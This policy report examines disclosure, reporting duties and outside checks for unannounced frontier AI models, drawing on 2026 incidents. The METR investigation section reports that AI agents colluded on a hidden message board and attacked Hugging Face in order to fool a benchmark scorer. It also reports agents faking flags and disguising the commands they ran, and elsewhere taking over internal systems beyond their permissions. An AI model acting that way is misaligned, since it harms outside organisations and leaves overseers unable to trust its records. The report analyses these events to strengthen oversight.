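A developer would update the regulator every three months, or within 14 days if something undermined its previous argument that internal use was safe. If the 14 days had started when widespread internal use of Mythos Preview began, a report would have been due by 10 March 2026, 16 days before the leak and 28 days before the announcement. But 14 days is too slow for incidents. OpenAI found signs on 5 July that agents had taken over its package manager, so an update would have been due on 19 July, nearly a week after the agents had finished at Hugging Face.

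### Who should learn what, and when

*AI Behind Closed Doors* found that other safety-critical industries commonly use "targeted transparency on safety-critical information". The table applies that idea to unannounced models. The 14-day and 90-day periods come from Delaney and colleagues and from Charnock and colleagues. The 72-hour period comes from state laws that take effect in 2027. The other times, including all those for affected parties, are suggestions based on what would have helped in the 2026 incidents.

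| Information | Regulator | Affected party | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Before its first run with tools that connect outside the sandbox. For: officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. Against: it creates paperwork for versions that nobody will use. | Before any test meant to touch its systems. For: the owner can refuse. Against: news of the model may leak. | In the next 90-day report. For: people can prepare for stronger models. Against: rivals may speed up. |
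| What it can do | Within 14 days of a large gain, otherwise every 90 days. For: defenders get an early warning. Against: scores can mislead, and good tests are expensive. | As soon as an ability threatens a system it runs. For: it has time to protect itself. Against: each extra person who knows may leak the flaw. | A summary every 90 days, with technical details after repairs. For: the public bears part of the risk. Against: even a summary shows attackers what is possible. |
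| What it has access to | Before the developer grants high-risk access. For: access limits how much damage a model can do. Against: the answer reveals valuable working methods. | Before the model receives access to its systems or data. For: it can set limits. Against: asking permission slows ordinary work with online services. | Broad categories, every 90 days. For: people can see whether AI is building its successor. Against: thieves learn where to aim. |
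| How it is contained | Before a risky test, and within 14 days of a failure. For: an expert may spot a hole. Against: the regulator's files become a target for spies. | After an incident, as far as it concerns that party. For: it can judge whether the agent could return. Against: the answer may expose an unrepaired flaw. | Types of safeguard and how often they fail, every 90 days. For: outsiders can compare companies. Against: details could help a model evade them. |
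| What has gone wrong | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. For: officials can warn others. Against: early accounts are often wrong. | Within a day of finding evidence. For: it can shut off stolen credentials. Against: a false alarm wastes its time. | Once victims know and urgent repairs are done, with a fixed latest date. For: others can check their own systems. Against: fear of publicity may make companies look less hard. |

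Google DeepMind has made a promise that would cover much of what regulators should be told. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of what the company might share with governments: the model's relevant characteristics, test results, and plans for reducing the risk. The review gave this promise half marks because of words such as "may" and "aim to". The promise also applies only after the company has found a serious risk that it hasn't dealt with, so a government would learn nothing about a danger that the company had missed or underestimated.

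### Warning the affected party

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still largely decide how, when and what to report. Google told the public about the Gemini break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Arnold and Llerena, two lawyers, argue that the July intrusion shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

An affected party can act on much less than a regulator needs. In a first message, the developer could name the account the agent used, the time and the flaw, and say that the rest is unknown. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited until its investigation was finished, which would be sensible for a final report but not for a warning. The recipient of a mistaken warning loses some hours checking its records, but if a warning comes a month late, a stolen password may have worked for that whole month. The developer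 should also have to make sure that a responsible person has read the message, so sending it to an inbox for public tips would not be enough.

Investigators need more information than a short warning can include. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools as useful evidence. It separates what developers should put in an incident report from what they should keep for investigators who ask. This separation would ease the conflict between disclosure and trade secrets. Services Australia didn't need OpenAI's full logs to fix a security flaw in its website, but an investigator would need them to find out why the agent attacked the site.

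### Could reporting duties discourage testing?

A company that must report the problems it finds has a reason not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues mention this risk for governance disclosures, and it applies at least as strongly to incidents. If the duty covers only what a company discovers, companies that monitor poorly will have less to report and will look safer than they are. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to search its old test runs. Under a badly designed reporting rule, its lawyers might have advised against the search.

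One answer is to require developers to monitor as well as report, so that failing to monitor is itself a violation. Another is to make reports routine. Delaney and colleagues want a "deliberately low" threshold for including misbehaviour, so that developers report possible warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. If every large developer reports twenty minor events a quarter, any one of them is less likely to cause a scandal, and a developer that reports none looks suspicious.

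Legislators can also treat near misses differently from actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* presents the degree of harm and the reporter's anonymity as separate choices, so a rule could accept anonymous reports of near misses but require names for break-ins. Anonymity would help employees more than companies, because there are so few frontier developers that an official could often guess which one had sent a technical report.

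### Limits on compelled speech in US law

A duty to publish faces an extra obstacle in the United States, where the First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the burden is reasonable. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so confidentiality alone doesn't protect a disclosure requirement from a First Amendment challenge.

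It is unclear how courts would treat a similar duty for unannounced models. A statement that a model exists, or that it broke into a website on 18 June, is factual. A requirement to argue that a catastrophic risk is acceptable is easier to challenge, because experts disagree about such risks. *Zauderer* also concerned advertising, and a developer doesn't advertise a model it keeps secret. In the law's favor, the 2024 cases involved companies' opinions about what other people post, whereas an AI developer would be describing its own model, much as drug companies describe their products to the FDA. A law that asked mainly for facts would be easier to defend, but risk reports would lose some of the reasoning that makes them useful.

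### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to move to different methods. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and exact timeline.

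VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with two US government bodies since the summer. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US networks, and the other was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI testing. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China could steal the work.

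The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes this second notice as calling the discoveries "a significant threat". The two notices can both be right, since a military secret may have to stay safe for decades, but few readers could have worked that out. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern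 encryption.

Telling the government first made sense because an attacker who knows which piece of mathematics is weak knows where to look, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Anthropic had published openly when the danger was smaller. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. It is sensible to publish quickly when nobody depends on the broken method, and more slowly when many people do.

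The burden fell on affected parties, which in this case include almost anyone who runs a website or sends a private message. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to new encryption in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Other organisations heard later. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and five other companies publicly backed the switch on the day of the warning. Some of them had probably heard in advance, but a hospital or a small bank probably had not. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so switching in December does not protect a message sent in September. A vague warning in September would not have let most organisations switch in time, but it might have made them more careful about what they sent.

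The NSA's guidance partly solved this problem. It told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, but didn't reveal what the companies had found. Such guidance can tell affected parties what to do without revealing the reason to attackers. However, it was aimed mainly at government systems and their contractors. The Rupture Brief notes that bitcoin users couldn't tell from the companies' statement whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected.

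Asking companies to pause research is harder to defend than asking them to keep a finding quiet for a while. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. A pause would protect people only if rivals were well behind or needed to steal the work to catch up. A developer that expects officials to stop its research after a report may also delay the report or avoid the test.

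### Early secrecy and the right to know

Early secrecy can serve safety because it gives defenders time to make repairs, makes companies more willing to share embarrassing details, and avoids alarming rivals into a race. These reasons support delaying disclosure more strongly than they support never telling the public, because defenders eventually finish their repairs and rivals eventually build similar models.

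The case for telling the public is that people outside the company bear part of the risk from its models without having agreed to it, and often without gaining anything from a model that never goes on sale. They can't take precautions against a danger they don't know about, or ask their representatives to limit it. Congress accepted a version of this argument for chemicals after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. It required companies to tell local officials and fire departments about the hazardous chemicals they store, and gave the public access to much of this information. A company may keep a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but must reveal it to a doctor who needs it to treat a patient.

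That arrangement suits information about a model's existence, general abilities and past accidents. It suits cryptographic flaws less well, because knowing that a mathematical weakness exists encourages people to search for it, whereas knowing that a factory stores chlorine doesn't help anyone make chlorine. The right to know is therefore a stronger argument for announcing Model 2 than for publishing the method behind the December findings.

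Secrecy also depends on trusting whoever receives the secret. The NSA has an interest in both breaking and protecting codes. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers published its tool in 2017. Attackers then used the tool in the WannaCry ransomware attack. Nothing suggests that the agency has exploited the new findings, and it has pressed organisations to move away from vulnerable methods.

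VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of the cooperation over encryption. If the account is right, some unannounced models already face real government oversight, but outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Each quarter, the government could publish how many models it reviewed and delayed, which wouldn't help attackers. It could give its reasons later, by a date set in advance, much as security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Cases involving cryptography would need longer, and someone outside the NSA should have to approve each extension.

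## How could outsiders check what a developer reports?

Outsiders have few ways to find a model that its developer has never mentioned. Before 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face announced that an unknown model had attacked it, OpenAI's employees were the only realistic source of information about the prototype. A regulator might have learned from records of computing power that OpenAI was training something large. Outside investigators learned far more, but only after the intrusion and because OpenAI gave them access. Laws against false statements were little help because OpenAI had said nothing about the prototype.

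### Records of large computing runs

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that an outside company often knows about them, either because it sold them or because it rents them out. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore need

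10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

for 90 days. Nobody can rent that many without the supplier noticing. A regulator could require suppliers to report such customers, then ask each customer what it was training.

Checking computing suppliers' bills would work best for a company that nobody suspected of training frontier models, and less well for OpenAI, which everyone knows uses huge amounts of computing. A developer with a million chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only about 3 per cent of its capacity. The supplier's bill wouldn't show whether that 3 per cent went to a secret model, a known one or customers' questions. A developer that owns its data centres doesn't receive such a bill.

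Computing records also reveal little about how a model behaves. OpenAI described the prototype as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", so an official with complete and accurate records might have assumed that OpenAI was training its next product. A chip count would not have shown how differently OpenAI had trained the prototype.

The US government has considered using suppliers' records, but mainly to monitor foreign developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report where they had very large computing clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models, but not US customers such as OpenAI.

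Outsiders can't be sure which companies have crossed California's threshold. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026. It leaves out Anthropic and Google, presumably because neither had published its training computation. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, taking into account whether anyone besides the developer can verify who is covered.

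### Employees who raise the alarm

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the intrusion. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces the article's opening, which adds that, according to the employees, the company introduced no new security protocols.

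If an employee had gone to the state instead, legal protection would have depended on what the employee reported. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The employee must also be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May could reasonably have been alarmed without being able to argue that 50 people might die. LawAI expects this threshold to discourage reporting, because nobody can calculate such odds for a new technology.

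Reporting a breach of the law would have been easier, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken the law. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, so an employee could have told the Attorney General that the company was no longer doing so, without having to predict a catastrophe.

LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene unless someone has broken the law. Employees' reports are as confidential as companies' incident reports, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

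The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter. This could help when executives dismiss a warning, as in the case The New York Times described, because the board would also hear about it. But if only a few people used the model, as with the prototype, the company may be able to guess who sent an anonymous report.

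An employee who sues over retaliation has a fairly strong position, because once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's penalty for retaliation is weak, at up to $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each.

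SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This is a serious omission because AI companies often hire outsiders to test models for dangers. An employee of a testing company like Irregular may know about an unannounced model that most of the developer's staff have never heard of.

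Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is even patchier. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who saw the danger of the Hugging Face intrusion beforehand and told a government body. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The report would not have to involve a broken law or 50 potential victims. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August, both were still proposals.

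Legal protection may not be enough to make people speak. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in October 2026 three former employees alleged that OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, whistleblowers face a practical problem, because almost everything about an unannounced model is secret and an employee can hardly document a concern without handling sensitive information.

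### Three investigators at OpenAI

After the intrusion, OpenAI voluntarily let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

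The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They estimated that this covered just over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the board.

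They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the prototype and 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation also gave a more precise account of the motive: the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. In ExploitGym, an agent must capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has hacked the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking anything, but they wrongly believed that the software would check how they had obtained them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring software and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records.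 An AI model classified the agents' interests, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

The agents were well organised. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI redacted, sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents gave up their chance of passing their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others. Most knew that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents had a strong incentive to cheat because, by the test creators' estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

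Agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to want to fool the scorer rather than people. But anyone checking a developer's account relies on such records. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the system that held the message board, which OpenAI didn't copy until 20 July. METR thinks agents are unlikely to have altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

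### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators reported strict limits on their access. They couldn't run the prototype, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request it. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly, and whether its planned repairs would be adequate. It also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

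OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, citing intellectual property. Those details matter because the EU's AI Act is more likely to cover a model that staff used for real work than one they only tested. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

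Another weakness was that the investigators had too much data to read themselves, so they left most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary, for example, didn't make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

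OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* drew partly on the outside investigators' assessment. The investigators had not seen the report before publication and did not check its claims, so agreement between the two documents is weaker confirmation than it seems. METR's work also depends on good relations with AI companies. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

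The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI should have prevented it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The commenter argued that if companies won't grant this voluntarily, legislators should consider requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents. METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR later reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps.

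More outsiders may soon get access to developers' systems. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators embedded access to the company's systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. That month California also passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certification may help a company or regulator find a competent investigator, but it won't secure access unless the developer is required to grant it. ARI and its allies made a similar point in their September letter to Senate leaders, writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

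### Asking the developer directly

A government can also demand information. The EU's AI Office can do this, but it could not enforce its demands until August 2026. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to answer questions without first accusing it of anything. In January 2024, it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies about their investments and partnerships.

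An official who had never heard of the prototype couldn't have requested its test results. But the official could have asked OpenAI to list every model above a certain training computation, including models it didn't plan to release, and to describe any case in which a model under test had reached an outside system. A truthful answer in June 2026 would probably have included the prototype, if the prototype had crossed the threshold by then. The answer might still have left out the message board, which even OpenAI's incident leaders didn't know about in July. There is no public sign that any government asked OpenAI such a question before July.

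### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

These rules make a company's published claims more trustworthy, but they don't require the company to disclose a model. OpenAI had made no public statement about the prototype before the intrusion, so it had said nothing false about the model. Misleading claims are also easier to catch when many people can read them. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to SB 53 dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for internally used models. Developers now send the state confidential summaries, so employees and outside researchers can't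 compare them with what they know.

If a developer redacts a document it publishes under the law, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator with legal powers could later check whether the redaction had hidden a danger.

### Four AI incidents out of 307

Securities law also punishes false statements, and it requires public companies to tell investors about important risks. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often these rules lead companies to disclose AI incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which collects cases mostly from news coverage. They linked 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the company's filings for the 12 months after each incident.

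Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3 per cent) appeared in a filing as specific events. Another 3 appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a regulator's action. For 278 of the rest, the company's filings contained general warnings about AI, but the warning matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of these cases.

The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost them money or led to formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise. The researchers did not detect that more severe incidents were more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosures they could easily have missed such a pattern. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents. When the researchers left out the five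 companies with the most incidents, 92.5 per cent of the remainder still had no substantive disclosure.

Chincholikar and Chawla don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most AI incidents don't affect a large company's finances much. Their sample leaves out 243 incidents at private companies and internal failures that never reached the press. Before 16 July, the July prototype would have been left out for both reasons, since OpenAI was private and nobody outside it knew about the model.

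A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings before and after each one and reached a similar result. In half of the cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. For system failures, which include security flaws, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in 67 per cent of cases. But such a disclosure can be very general. Meta's January 2026 filing, for example, warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". A sentence like that might count as covering the July intrusion, but a reader couldn't learn from it that a particular prototype existed.

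General disclosure law is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to report AI incidents, but a more specific disclosure rule could work better. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the form on which companies already report important cyberattacks. That would help with listed companies such as Google's parent, but private developers would still not have to file anything.

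### What each check could have revealed before 16 July

| Check | Did it exist before 16 July? | What it could have revealed about the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' computing records | The records existed, but US suppliers had no general duty to share them | At best, a training run about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Employees | Yes, with partial legal protection | That it existed, that OpenAI's monitoring was weak, and that agents had already got around restrictions in May and June |
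| Outside investigators | METR had assessed OpenAI in February and March, before the first known problems in May | The message board and the start of the attack, if they had been reading transcripts during the July tests |
| Government requests | The power existed, but no such request is publicly known | Its name and purpose, if an official had asked for a full list of models |
| Penalties for false statements | Yes, under SB 53 | Nothing directly, because OpenAI had not mentioned it |
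| Securities filings | Not for OpenAI, which was private | Nothing |

Employees are a much better check than the others, but relying on them requires a few people to risk their careers. Combining the checks would make their part easier. A law could require every large developer to give a regulator a quarterly list of its models, with fines for omissions. Officials could compare the list with a rough total from suppliers' records. An employee who noticed a missing model could report a plain violation of the law without having to show that the model was dangerous.
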